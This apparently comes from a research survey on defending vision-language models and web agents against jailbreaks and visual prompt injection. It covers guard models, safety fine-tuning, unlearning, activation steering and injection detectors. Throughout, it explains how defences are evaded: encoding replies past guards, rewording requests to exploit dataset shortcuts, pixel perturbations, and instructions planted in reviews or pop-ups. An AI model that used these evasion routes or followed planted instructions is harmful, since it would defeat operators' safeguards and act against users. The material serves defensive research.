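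A guard has less reason to wait for the model's answer when a request is openly harmful. He and colleagues tested eight guards with the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using each guard to check either requests or answers. On five benchmarks of harmful requests, every guard prevented more harm when it checked the request, with gains ranging from less than 0.1 to 8.2 percentage points. But checking the answer often interfered less with legitimate use. On four benchmarks that also reward helpful answers and attention to context, the model scored 67.2% without a guard. With GuardReasoner-Omni, the score fell to 47.8% when the guard checked requests and to 61.5% when it checked answers.

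**Encoded answers.** The case for screening answers depends on the guard being able to read whatever the user can read. A model that can decode a disguised request may also be able to encode its reply, which the user could decode after it passes the guard. Encoding the reply makes the attack harder, because errors can ruin a long answer, but better models will make fewer errors. An operator could block every answer that the guard cannot read, but this would also block some legitimate code, data and text in rare languages.

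A guard can misjudge even plainly written answers. Wei and colleagues found that many jailbroken answers contain safety warnings along with the harmful content. A guard that treats such a warning as a sign of refusal would let these answers through.

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the image and the request. For example, "The lift is at the end of the corridor" is harmless unless the user's photograph shows a fire. A guard that reads only the answer can't detect this kind of harm. It needs the image and the request too, so it still has to make the difficult judgement of what they mean in combination, although the answer gives it some extra evidence.

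Guard models still misjudge some disguised requests. On MMDS, a set of conversations that can hide harmful intent across several turns, GuardReasoner-VL's F1 score was 0.57 for requests and 0.23 for answers, while SingGuard-8B scored 0.99 and 0.90. Another benchmark, MSSBench, pairs the same request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. Without a guard, Qwen3-VL-4B reached a balanced accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best guard in He and colleagues' comparison, their own JudiAct, raised this to 64.7% when it checked requests and 61.6% when it checked answers. Part of the problem is that people disagree about such cases. Two annotators who independently chose among JudiAct's four actions differed in about one case in seven.

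*ReasoningGuard* (2025) points out that Llama Guard 3 acts only after the full answer has been written. Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user may have read the harmful part by then. The operator can hold back the text until the check is finished, but then every user has to wait for the whole answer.

A fast guard adds little to that wait. Nemotron 3.5 took 76 milliseconds to check an image with text, and Llama Guard 4 took 118. Guards that write out their reasoning are much slower. In measurements by He and colleagues, the median was 4.5 seconds for JudiAct and 4.9 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B. Running a separate large guard also takes computing power and, according to *PGuard*, can raise the total cost of serving a model to 2.7 times the original.

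PGuard avoids most of this by checking the answer as the model writes it. It reuses internal signals that the model already computes, and added only 1.9% overhead for inputs with images. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This figure may be too optimistic for disguised requests. The first tenth of an answer probably contains little of the harmful content, so PGuard may be reacting partly to the request, which the model's internal signals also reflect. If a disguise weakens that early sign, PGuard could flag the answer later, after the user has seen more of it. PGuard also needs access to the internal signals, which a company that rents its model from another provider does not have.

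## Safety training of the whole model

Developers can train the vision-language model itself to refuse harmful requests instead of adding a separate guard model. This should work against more attacks than an input filter because it changes how the model answers, whether a request arrives as typed text, text in an image or a picture. But the model may learn to refuse only requests that resemble its training examples.

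### How learning to use images weakens refusals

In visual instruction tuning, developers train a language model on questions and answers about images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after this stage using text-only questions, so the presence of an image could not explain any difference.

Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 9.5% of the harmful questions in the XSTest benchmark, while LLaVA answered 26.5%. XSTest also has harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Vicuna answered 74.0% of these and LLaVA 91.2%. Both models have a d′ of about 2.0, which means they distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones about equally well. Visual instruction tuning seems to have made the model more willing to answer both kinds of question. The 13-billion-parameter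 versions show the same pattern.

Harmful training data explains part of the change. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, but retraining without them lowered the share of harmful questions the model answered only to 22.5%. The ordinary examples probably caused most of the change, since they train the model to answer and rarely show a refusal.

### Restoring refusals with VLGuard

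In safety fine-tuning, let D_u be the set of harmful requests paired with refusals, and D_r the set of harmless requests paired with useful answers. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

ℓ_u(θ; D_u) + γ ℓ_r(θ; D_r),

where each ℓ measures how poorly the model reproduces the example answers and γ sets the importance of staying useful.

Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset for safety training. Its training set has 977 harmful images, each with one request and an answer explaining the harm. The other 1,023 images are harmless, and each comes with one harmless and one harmful request, so the model has to read the text to know which to refuse. This gives about 3,000 examples covering privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech.

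The team fine-tuned existing models on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors. Mixing VLGuard into the model's original training data worked about as well, although VLGuard made up only 0.3% of the data.

| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about harmless images, answered | 87.5% | 0.9% |
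| Requests with harmful images, answered | 72.6% | 0.2% |
| FigStep (requests written in images), answered | 90.4% | 0% |
| Typed harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix, answered | 78.3% | 13.1% |
| Harmless XSTest questions, answered | 91.2% | 80.8% |
| Average score on ordinary image tasks | 61.4 | 62.8 |

The 5,000 ordinary examples were needed to limit false refusals. Without them, the model answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, but its score on ordinary image tasks stayed at 61.6, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. The ordinary examples did not need images, as 5,000 text-only ones worked just as well.

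The results support the idea that safety training carries over between channels. A model trained without VLGuard's privacy examples still refused all the harmful privacy images in the test set. Attackers with access to the weights could still get more harmful answers by perturbing pixels, though fewer than from the original models. Adversarial training of the encoder addresses that weakness more directly. Safety fine-tuning also doesn't train a model to reject planted instructions that look harmless.

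### Learning from better and worse answers

VLGuard gives the model one answer to copy for each request, whereas preference training gives it two and teaches it to favour the better one. *SPA-VL* (2024) describes two ways to do this with images and text. PPO first trains a reward model on the pairs of answers, then trains the vision-language model to earn high rewards. DPO trains the vision-language model directly on the pairs.

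For an image m, a question q, a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[r(y⁺; m, q) − r(y⁻; m, q)]).

Here, r measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, σ is the logistic function, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one.

Such pairs show which answer is better, but not whether the image made the difference. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, therefore made 10,115 pairs of inputs with identical text and different images, one safe and one unsafe. For example, a request for help planning an event may be harmless on its own but unsafe beside a picture of a riot. An image-editing model changed some safe images into unsafe ones and some unsafe images into safe ones, so that traces of editing would not give away the label. A second loss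 compares the same answer y with its own image m and the contrasting image m′:

−log σ(β[r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)]).

The table shows the share of answers judged harmless, averaged over eight sets of harmful requests:

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5% | 80.8% | 92.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on ContraSafe-VL | 87.1% | 89.0% | 90.5% |
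| Then preference training on SPA-VL | 93.8% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| Then preference training on ContraSafe-VL | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

The supervised step lowered the share of harmless answers on JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreaks, from 72.5% to 54.3% for Qwen2-VL and to 62.9% for InternVL3.5, even though average scores rose. Training models to copy refusals of plainly worded requests may therefore not help them refuse disguised ones. Preference training on ContraSafe-VL raised both models' JailBreakV scores to about 85%.

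ContraSafe-VL's lead over SPA-VL is less certain. The guard model that judged the answers, SingGuard-8B, had also helped to label ContraSafe-VL's training inputs, which could favour models trained on them. All the preference-trained models had also started with supervised training on ContraSafe-VL. The contrasting images seem to help, because removing them from Qwen2-VL's training gave a worse balance between safety and false refusals.

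### Unlearning harmful answers from text alone

Harmful examples that combine images and text are hard to collect, so *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety training on text alone is enough. The premise is that all inputs end up in one language model, so teaching that model not to produce harmful answers should work whatever form a request takes.

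Their method, a form of machine unlearning, trains only the language model and minimises

−0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep.

L_harm is the usual training loss on a harmful answer, so subtracting it makes that answer less likely. L_refuse makes a refusal more likely, and L_keep penalises any change from the original model's answers to ordinary questions.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rate of one attack that combines images and text fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, and the rate for a mixed set of such attacks fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. Accuracy on ordinary image questions stayed at about 68%. Training took 2.2 hours, compared with roughly 14 hours for training on images and text. The tests did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the effect on false refusals is unknown.

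Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with images brings no benefit, but their comparison does not support this. They trained the image version only on FigStep's small set of requests, and the text version on a broad collection of harmful questions. Supervised fine-tuning on a more varied image set lowered the success rates of the same attacks to 7.9% and 6.8%, close to the text-only results. The variety of the examples may matter more than whether they include images.

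Zong and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on text-only refusals stopped typed harmful requests but lowered FigStep's success rate only from 90.4% to 87.0%. But in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, text-only unlearning cut FigStep's success rate to below 5% on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to the language model in three different ways. The training method therefore seems to affect whether text-only safety training carries over to images.

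The same paper supports part of the premise with a test in the opposite direction. After unlearning on images, the models also refused more typed requests if the training changed the language model. Changing only the encoder or connector had no effect on typed requests.

Text-only unlearning was much less reliable against new styles of text in images. In a test of three models on 90 images in 11 styles, Llama Guard 4 rated 16% to 39% of each model's answers as unsafe, and 58% to 69% contained no refusal phrase. The true rate is hard to establish because Llama Guard missed 74% of the answers from unlearned models that people judged unsafe, while phrase matching counted some useless text as successful attacks.

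The paper's remedy, CrossInf, looks for the parts of the language model through which text training most affects behaviour on images, and trains only those. Llama Guard then found no unsafe answers to the 90 images, but this is weak evidence because it misses many unsafe answers. The improvement measured by phrase matching also depends on choosing the best setting for each model on the same 90 images. With the setting used for InstructBLIP in the paper's other tests, the phrase-matching rate rose from 57.7% to 63.5%.

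A shared language model explains why safety training on text can carry over to images, but it does not guarantee that it will. This is consistent with Li, Zhang and colleagues' finding that models process typed requests and harmful images differently when refusing them.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Training on images and text can also teach a model to rely on superficial cues. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of VLGuard's training requests. More than 80% of the harmless requests begin with the same question word, while "Share" opens only harmful ones. A model can therefore reproduce many of the correct answers from the first word alone, without assessing harm.

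To test for this shortcut, the researchers reworded harmful requests to begin with the common question word, and harmless ones to begin with "Share". They allowed three rewordings of each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. Each harmless request had one rewording.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful, original wording: answered | Harmful, reworded: answered | Harmless, original wording: refused | Harmless, reworded: refused |
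|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard mixed into training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Three attempts make any attack more likely to succeed, but this cannot explain the whole increase, because a single rewording raised the success rate on the VLGuard-trained model from 0.2% to about 25%. Rewordings without the common question word were ineffective. The false refusals are even clearer evidence of a shortcut, because "Share" had no effect on the model without safety training.

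The shortcut also weakens VLGuard's result on text-in-image attacks. FigStep's success rate against the VLGuard-trained model rose from 0% to 20% when the researchers changed the typed text that accompanies the image. Blurring the images or adding noise hardly changed either kind of error, which suggests the shortcut is in the text.

Preference training has the same problem. A LLaVA model trained with PPO on SPA-VL gave harmful answers about 12% of the time. Rewording the requests once with an opening that is rare in SPA-VL raised this to nearly 30%, and repeated attempts raised it to more than 60%. The question word that made the VLGuard-trained model answer harmful requests instead raised this model's false refusals from 39% to 79%, so the word's effect evidently came from the dataset.

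Chen and colleagues propose unlearning as a remedy because it does not need to pair harmful requests with refusals. NPO treats harmful requests as negative examples and moves the model away from its original behaviour on them. RMU disrupts the internal signals M(x) for a harmful request and its answer x by minimising

‖M(x) − c·v‖²,

where v is a random vector and c sets its scale. Both methods also train on ordinary examples to keep the model useful, and accuracy on general image questions fell by only one to two percentage points.

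Unlearning made the models much less sensitive to the opening word, but with RMU, 94% of answers to harmful requests were irrelevant text and 5% were refusals. Irrelevant text prevents harm but does not tell the user why the model hasn't helped. The rewording test exploits a weakness that Chen and colleagues had found in supervised fine-tuning. An attacker who studied the unlearned models might find a different one.

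### Refusals that depend on the form of the answer

A shortcut can also involve the kind of output a user requests. Many vision-language models can mark a location in an image with a point or box, which lets a robot pick up an object or an agent click a button. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked five models 15,401 harmful questions, once for an answer in words and once for a location. When the image was harmful only in combination with the question, the models refused on average 62.9% of requests for words but only 19.4% of requests for a location.

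The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures of examples. The last column shows false refusals on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that can look unsafe:

| Form of the safety examples | Harmful requests for words, refused | Harmful requests for a location, refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples added | 78.0% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 27.3% |
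| Locations only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 24.7% |

Training on answers in words made the model more likely to refuse in words but less likely to refuse to mark a location. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since the words-only mixture had 20 refusals and the locations-only mixture had 100, but 20 were enough to improve the answers in words. The effect of the harmless examples also depended on their form. When none of them asked for an answer in words, the model refused more than half of MOSSBench's harmless requests.

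The model can still generalise if the training examples cover both forms of answer. Training on both raised refusals to mark a location from 4.9% to 68.9% on robot-safety questions, a subject missing from the training data. These results suggest that developers should vary the wording of requests, the images and the form of the answer, and include harmless examples of each kind.

### Models that reason before answering

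Researchers disagree about how reasoning affects safety. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* cites evidence that training multimodal models to reason can make them substantially less safe. *DeepSight* (2026) reports an average safety rate of 56.3% for multimodal models that reason and 53.8% for those that don't. The difference is small and may partly reflect which models are in each group.

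Developers can train these models on example answers that explain the danger. The training set in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) has 4,000 examples in which the text links objects in two images to create a risk. A larger model wrote the example answers by reasoning about that risk. In principle, such answers make a shortcut based on a single word less useful, because the model being trained has to learn to reproduce the explanation as well as the refusal.

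Explanations do not prevent false refusals, however. According to figures from Rong and colleagues, cited by Shayegani and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking originally refused 21% of MOSSBench's harmless requests. It refused 95% after fine-tuning on VLGuard and 64% after training with Think-in-Safety, which uses reasoning written by a stronger model.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) instead trains the model on reasoning it wrote itself. Adding a safety instruction to the request did not produce good enough examples, so the method guides the model in stages, first to identify the harm in its reasoning and then to give a suitable final answer. With the same training requests, the method matched the attack success rate of training on another model's reasoning and caused fewer false refusals.

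The final answer needs its own training because a model's reasoning can favour refusing a harmful request while its answer still complies. Shayegani and colleagues asked the reasoning model VisionReasoner-7B to pick out a person based on a stereotype. Its reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but it marked a person in more than 99%. After fine-tuning that included refusals to mark a location, it refused 95.8% of these requests, but it dropped its usual output format when it did so, which could break software that expects coordinates. A second version kept the format by returning placeholder coordinates, and refused 83.8%.

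## Correcting the model's internal signals while it answers

Some defences correct the numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular input, without changing its weights. Safety training does change the weights, which affects how the model processes every later input.

At each layer, a language model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Researchers can average the activations separately for two groups of inputs, such as harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. An operator can measure how far an image shifts a request's activations along that direction, then reverse the shift.

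Suppose activations had only two numbers. A typed request has the activation (1, 2), and attaching an image moves it to (6, 2), a shift of (5, 0). Let the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Projecting the shift onto d means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. The image has therefore moved the request 3 units along d. Subtracting 3d = (1.8, 2.4) from (6, 2) gives (4.2, −0.4). The rest of the image's effect, a shift of (3.2, −2.4), is at right angles to d and remains.

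### How an image can move a request away from refusal

*VLM-Guard* (2025), which is unrelated to the VLGuard dataset, reports that LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 15% of harmful requests sent as plain text and to 34% when a blank image was attached. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when sent as text but overlapped when a blank image was attached to each. The paper concludes that the model distinguishes less clearly between harmful and harmless requests when they include an image.

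Wei and colleagues disagree. Many earlier studies moved the harmful content from the text into the image, so the change in wording could have caused the effect. Wei and colleagues kept the harmful text and only added images. In the internal signals of three models, harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed three separate groups, which simple classifiers could tell apart almost perfectly. They conclude that the models still recognise the harm, but that the image moves them into a state where they fail to refuse.

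The evidence for recognition is weaker than it looks because the harmless examples came from a different dataset, so the classifiers could have relied on differences in style. An intervention gives better evidence that the direction from refused to answered requests matters. When the researchers shifted refused requests along this direction, LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% to 80% of them. It answered at most 1.6% when the shift was the same size but in a random direction.

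An image can make a model more likely to answer, but a blank image made some of the models that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested refuse more often. An operator therefore has to measure the effect for each model.

### Removing part of the shift

Wei and colleagues' defence, JRS-Rem, applies the subtraction from the example at each layer:

1. Average the activations of 50 harmful requests that the model answered and 50 that it refused, all from HADES. The direction d points from the refused average to the answered average and has length 1.
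2. Process each new input with and without its image. Let h and h′ be the activations of the last token in the two cases, and Δh = h − h′.
3. Calculate the shift along the direction, s = Δh · d.
4. If s / ‖Δh‖ exceeds 0.2, replace h with h − s d before the model writes its first word.

In the two-dimensional example, s / ‖Δh‖ is 3/5, or 0.6, so JRS-Rem would correct the activation. The ratio is usually above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs.

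The table compares JRS-Rem with four other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The images in both attack columns contain a related picture and harmful keywords.

| Defence | Attack success, harmful typed text | Attack success, harmless typed text | MM-Vet score | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.0% | 32.1 | 64.0% |
| AdaShield, fixed warning | 29.0% | 35.2% | 27.3 | 39.5% |
| ECSO, without its self-check | 31.6% | 44.1% | 30.1 | 57.8% |
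| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 60.4% | 30.0 | 64.1% |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 52.6% | 15.3 | 45.2% |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 35.3% | 31.6 | 64.0% |

ShiftDC also removes part of the image's shift, but it finds the direction to remove by comparing harmful and harmless text. Its weaker results suggest that comparing refused and answered requests is more useful. CMRM estimates the shift with a blank image and subtracts all of it, not just the part that affects refusal, which probably explains its large losses on ordinary questions. The comparison is unfair to ECSO because Wei and colleagues left out the self-check that normally lets harmless answers through, so their version replaced the image with a caption every time.

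JRS-Rem also made other attacks on LLaVA less successful. The success rate fell from 76.1% to 11.3% for HADES images with pixel perturbations, and from 85.2% to 14.9% for an attack that shuffles its harmful content. For three versions of MML, it fell from 64–68% to 9–10%. However, the researchers left the harmful request in the typed text and transformed only the image, so this did not test MML's ability to hide a request.

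Correction helps less on newer models because fewer attacks succeed to begin with. On HADES, JRS-Rem reduced the attack success rate from 14.9% to 2.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B, but only from 2.4% to 0.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. It also lowered Qwen3-VL's ScienceQA score by 1.5 percentage points.

The small losses on harmless tasks are encouraging, but the tests were narrow. ScienceQA is multiple choice, and MME, on which LLaVA's score did not change, consists of yes-or-no questions. Neither shows whether long answers get worse or whether the model starts to refuse harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

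### Strengthening or reading the signal for harm

VLM-Guard takes its directions from typed requests, on which the language model's safety training works best. It collects the differences between the activations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests and finds the main directions in which they vary. Let these directions be the rows of V, with v₁ the most important. If h · v₁ > 0, the input resembles a harmful request, and VLM-Guard changes its activation to

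h* = h + α h VᵀV,

where α sets the strength. This amplifies the signs of harm, so that the model is more likely to refuse. The paper also describes removing the same component from the activation, and leaves it unclear how the two steps fit together.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLM-Guard lowered attack success from 34% to 6% for harmful text with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% for requests that need both image and text. A written safety reminder alone lowered the second figure to 10%, so that test was fairly easy. The evaluation covers only one model and measures answer quality by perplexity, which reflects how predictable a text is, so a fluent but wrong answer or a needless refusal can score well.

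HiddenDetect reads the signal without changing it. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, use the model's own output layer to convert the last token's activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. They do this at each layer ℓ, as if the model were about to write its answer there, and calculate

F_ℓ = cos(W h_ℓ, r).

W is the output layer, and r has a 1 for each of about 20 words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and a 0 for every other word. HiddenDetect sums F over the layers that best separate a few safe examples from a few unsafe ones, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

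The choice of layers strongly affects the AUROC, which for FigStep's images was 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50, the same as guessing, with only the unselected layers. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaked in later layers when an image accompanied a jailbreak, and that attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

| Test on LLaVA-1.6-7B (AUROC) | HiddenDetect | JailGuard | CIDER |
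|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.859 | 0.850 |
| FigStep as images | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.713 |
| FigStep as text | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| XSTest, text only | 0.868 | 0.662 | 0.652 |

These scores do not establish that HiddenDetect works on unfamiliar attacks, because the six unsafe examples used to select the layers included the formats of both FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The harmless images came from MM-Vet and look quite different from the attacks. HiddenDetect does less well on XSTest, which is harder because its harmless questions sound dangerous. The word list may contribute to false alarms because it includes "warning" and "caution", which a model might reasonably use when asked about the label on a medicine bottle.

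### Changing the next word or the next sentence

CoCA works on the scores from which the model chooses its next word. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *CoCA*, run the model twice at each step, once with a short safety instruction in the prompt and once without it. If z_S and z₀ are the resulting scores, the model chooses its next word from

softmax(z_S + α(z_S − z₀)),

where softmax converts scores into probabilities and α is 4 in the main tests. Suppose the instruction raises the score of "Sorry" from 1 to 2 and lowers that of "Here" from 3.5 to 3. With the instruction alone, "Here" is still more likely. CoCA changes the scores to 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 for "Sorry" and 3 + 4 × (−0.5) = 1 for "Here", so the model will probably start with an apology.

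The table shows attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over six MM-SafetyBench scenarios:

| Image | No defence | Safety instruction | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written words | 57% | 43% | 25% |
| Picture | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| Both | 62% | 60% | 48% |

CoCA can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. When the image combined words and a picture, the instruction had almost no effect and nearly half the attacks still succeeded. On FigStep, the attack success rate fell from 76.0% to 42.7%. Jia and colleagues also found large reductions with CoCA on LLaVA-1.5.

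CoCA's amplification can make attacks more successful. For written requests about illegal activities, a longer instruction that listed examples of crimes lowered attack success from 52.5% with no defence to 41.2% by itself. With CoCA, the same instruction raised it to 54.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a complex instruction produces a confusing difference in scores. An instruction that works by itself in a prompt may therefore not work with CoCA.

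On harmless tasks, LLaVA's MM-Vet score rose from 31.6 to 32.8, but its score on the reasoning part of MME fell from 355.7 to 319.3. Running the model twice for every word roughly doubles the computation.

*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) first uses CLIP to compare the image with a list of unsafe subjects. The model then writes its usual answer, and a reward model, trained to score answers by human preferences, rates its safety. The model rewrites the answer only if both checks find a problem. It starts again with the words "As an AI assistant," and writes five candidates for each sentence, and ETA keeps the one with the best combination of safety and relevance to the image.

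The opening words were not enough by themselves, because the model often began with a refusal, then continued with "However" and gave the harmful answer. On a set of harmful requests from SPA-VL, the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 46% to 31% with the opening words alone, to 32% with the sentence search alone, and to 17% with both.

ETA also reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 58.6% to 7.8% on FigStep, and from 97.5% to 22.5% on an attack that combined a perturbed image with text. With ECSO, the rate on the second attack was still 95.0%. ETA hardly changed scores on ordinary tasks. It added an average delay of about 0.1 seconds on ordinary questions, but these rarely trigger the sentence search, so flagged inputs will take longer.

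Requiring both checks to flag a problem limits false alarms but can miss split-intent attacks. The image in such an attack looks harmless, so it should pass the CLIP check, and the user would get the original answer even if the reward model scored that answer as unsafe.

### Whether one direction covers several attack families

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a single direction can work against more than one family of attack. They computed it from images with pictures and words, and it also worked on images with pixel perturbations. However, the perturbed images also contained the same kinds of pictures and words, so that test was not fully independent. Directions computed from two other datasets gave attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points of those for the original direction. Directions from a single type of harm, such as privacy violations, worked about as well on the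 other four types.

The arithmetic shows where such transfer should weaken. After the correction, the activation's position along d is

(h − s d) · d = h · d − (h − h′) · d = h′ · d,

which is its position for the text alone. If the text is openly harmful, this moves the model back towards refusal. If the text is harmless and the image carries the request, the model returns to where it would be for a harmless sentence. That could explain why 35.3% of such attacks still succeeded on LLaVA. It is not the whole explanation, because on InternVL-Chat-19B the same correction lowered their success from 67.7% to 3.6%.

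*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that directions taken from text defended considerably less well against perturbed images than directions taken from perturbed images. With no limit on the perturbation, attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded 9.1% of the time against ASTRA and 7.3% against the researchers' own method, NullSteer, both of which learn from perturbed images.

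A signal can even reverse from one attack to another. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a detector based on the model's gradients. On LLaVA, its AUROC was 1.0 for MML but 0.06 for UMK, which optimises an image and a text together. The detector almost always rated UMK attacks as safer than harmless inputs.

Some newer methods therefore use several directions. *SafeSteer* (2025) replaces the single average with a subspace, and *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (2025) combines separate directions for different kinds of toxic content. For now, one direction seems adequate for jailbreaks whose typed text is openly harmful, but an operator would need to test it on every other family of attacks.

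### Where the corrections fail

**Overcorrection.** A correction that is too broad removes useful information or causes false refusals. When Wei and colleagues lowered JRS-Rem's threshold from 0.2 to 0, LLaVA's ScienceQA accuracy fell from 64.0% to 59.3%, while attack success on HADES fell by only one point. NullSteer tries to prevent such losses. It collects activations from harmless inputs and calculates each correction only from the part of an activation at right angles to them. If all harmless activations lay on the horizontal axis of a two-dimensional plot, the correction would depend only on an activation's height above or below the axis, so activations on the axis would not change. This protects only inputs that resemble the harmless examples, and an unusual medical question may not resemble them.

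Wei and colleagues stopped every answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so their test would miss any harm that came later. JRS-Rem corrects the model only before its first word, so a model could begin with a refusal and then turn harmful, as Ding and colleagues observed with their opening phrase.

**Attacks that leave the signal normal.** JRS-Rem cannot correct a text-only jailbreak, because there is no image shift to remove. Defences that look for signs of refusal will probably miss both a perturbation that causes a false caption and a planted instruction to add a calendar entry, because neither gives the model anything it would normally refuse. Rewording a request can also help an attacker. In *SteerProbe* (2026), it raised the average rate of harmful answers under three such defences from 7.4% to 18.4%.

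JRS-Rem, VLM-Guard and NullSteer require access to read and change the model's activations, while HiddenDetect only needs to read them. Ye and colleagues call these white-box defences, and a company that rents its model cannot use them. CoCA needs the scores for all possible next words and control over how the model chooses among them. ETA needs no activations, but the operator must be able to set the opening words of an answer, request several versions of each sentence and run two additional models.

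## Instructions planted in what an agent sees

Defences that strengthen a model's refusals offer little protection when an input contains nothing the model would refuse, as is often the case in visual prompt injection. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The review includes a sentence telling the agent to use the Title field instead. Neither the owner's request nor the injected sentence is harmful in itself, and the agent may have good reason to edit a title on another day, but here the owner did not want that edit.

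Guard models that look for harmful content would miss the planted sentence for the same reason. The agent's action may also reveal little. A computer-use agent operates software by clicking and typing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position on the screen.

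Planted content can also mislead an agent either when it chooses an action or when it carries that action out. The review may persuade the agent to choose the Title field, or the agent may correctly choose the Description field but click inside the Title field because of a misleading advertisement on the page. A defence that checks only the agent's planned action would miss the misplaced click.

The attacker may own the website or be a user who can post on it, so planted instructions can appear in pop-ups, comments, emails or product photographs. Some attacks use faint pixel changes instead of words and are also pixel-perturbation attacks.

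### Warning the agent, reading the page and checking the action

Two defences leave the model under attack to decide whether to follow planted instructions. As with requests written in images, an operator can add a warning, which tells the agent to ignore pop-ups or reject anything that conflicts with the user's goal. In-context defence adds a few worked examples in which an agent reasons about suspicious content before planning its next action.

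A detector examines the page separately. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. WARD, a small vision-language model, classifies a page as malicious or harmless from the user's task, a screenshot and the page's HTML (the code that defines its content and links). SnapGuard measures how sharply the screenshot's brightness varies and uses text recognition to find phrases that call for an action.

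An action guard checks each click or keystroke that the agent proposes before it is carried out. One such guard, DeAction, compares the proposed action with the user's task, the current screenshot and a summary of earlier steps. If the action does not fit the task, DeAction blocks it and explains why, so that the agent can try something else. An action guard can stop an attack even if it does not recognise the planted instruction. But it has to work out what the action will do, and it may miss a harmful click on a button labelled "Continue", because clicking such a button seems to fit almost any task.

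Permission limits can block an attack even if nobody recognises it. An agent without permission to download files cannot download one, however convincing the page is.

### Detectors depend on visible instructions

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve detectors, including some that combine others, on test material that included 2,022 attack images and 948 harmless ones. The table shows the share of images that three of the image detectors flagged. GPT-4o was asked only whether an image contained a planted instruction. The combined detector flagged an image if any of five individual detectors did.

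| Screenshot shows | GPT-4o | JailGuard | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments containing instructions | 93% | 4% | 100% |
| Pop-ups, emails or messages stating a malicious task | 94% | 8% | 95% |
| Form elements containing instructions | 78% | 6% | 84% |
| Pop-ups telling the agent to click | 75% | 8% | 85% |
| Faint pixel changes to the page | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| A product photograph with faint pixel changes | 0% | 4% | 12% |
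| No attack (false alarms) | 0.3% | 5% | 17% |

The combined detector caught most attacks that added something visible to the page. But it flagged harmless screenshots more often than screenshots with faint pixel changes, so it was useless for detecting those changes.

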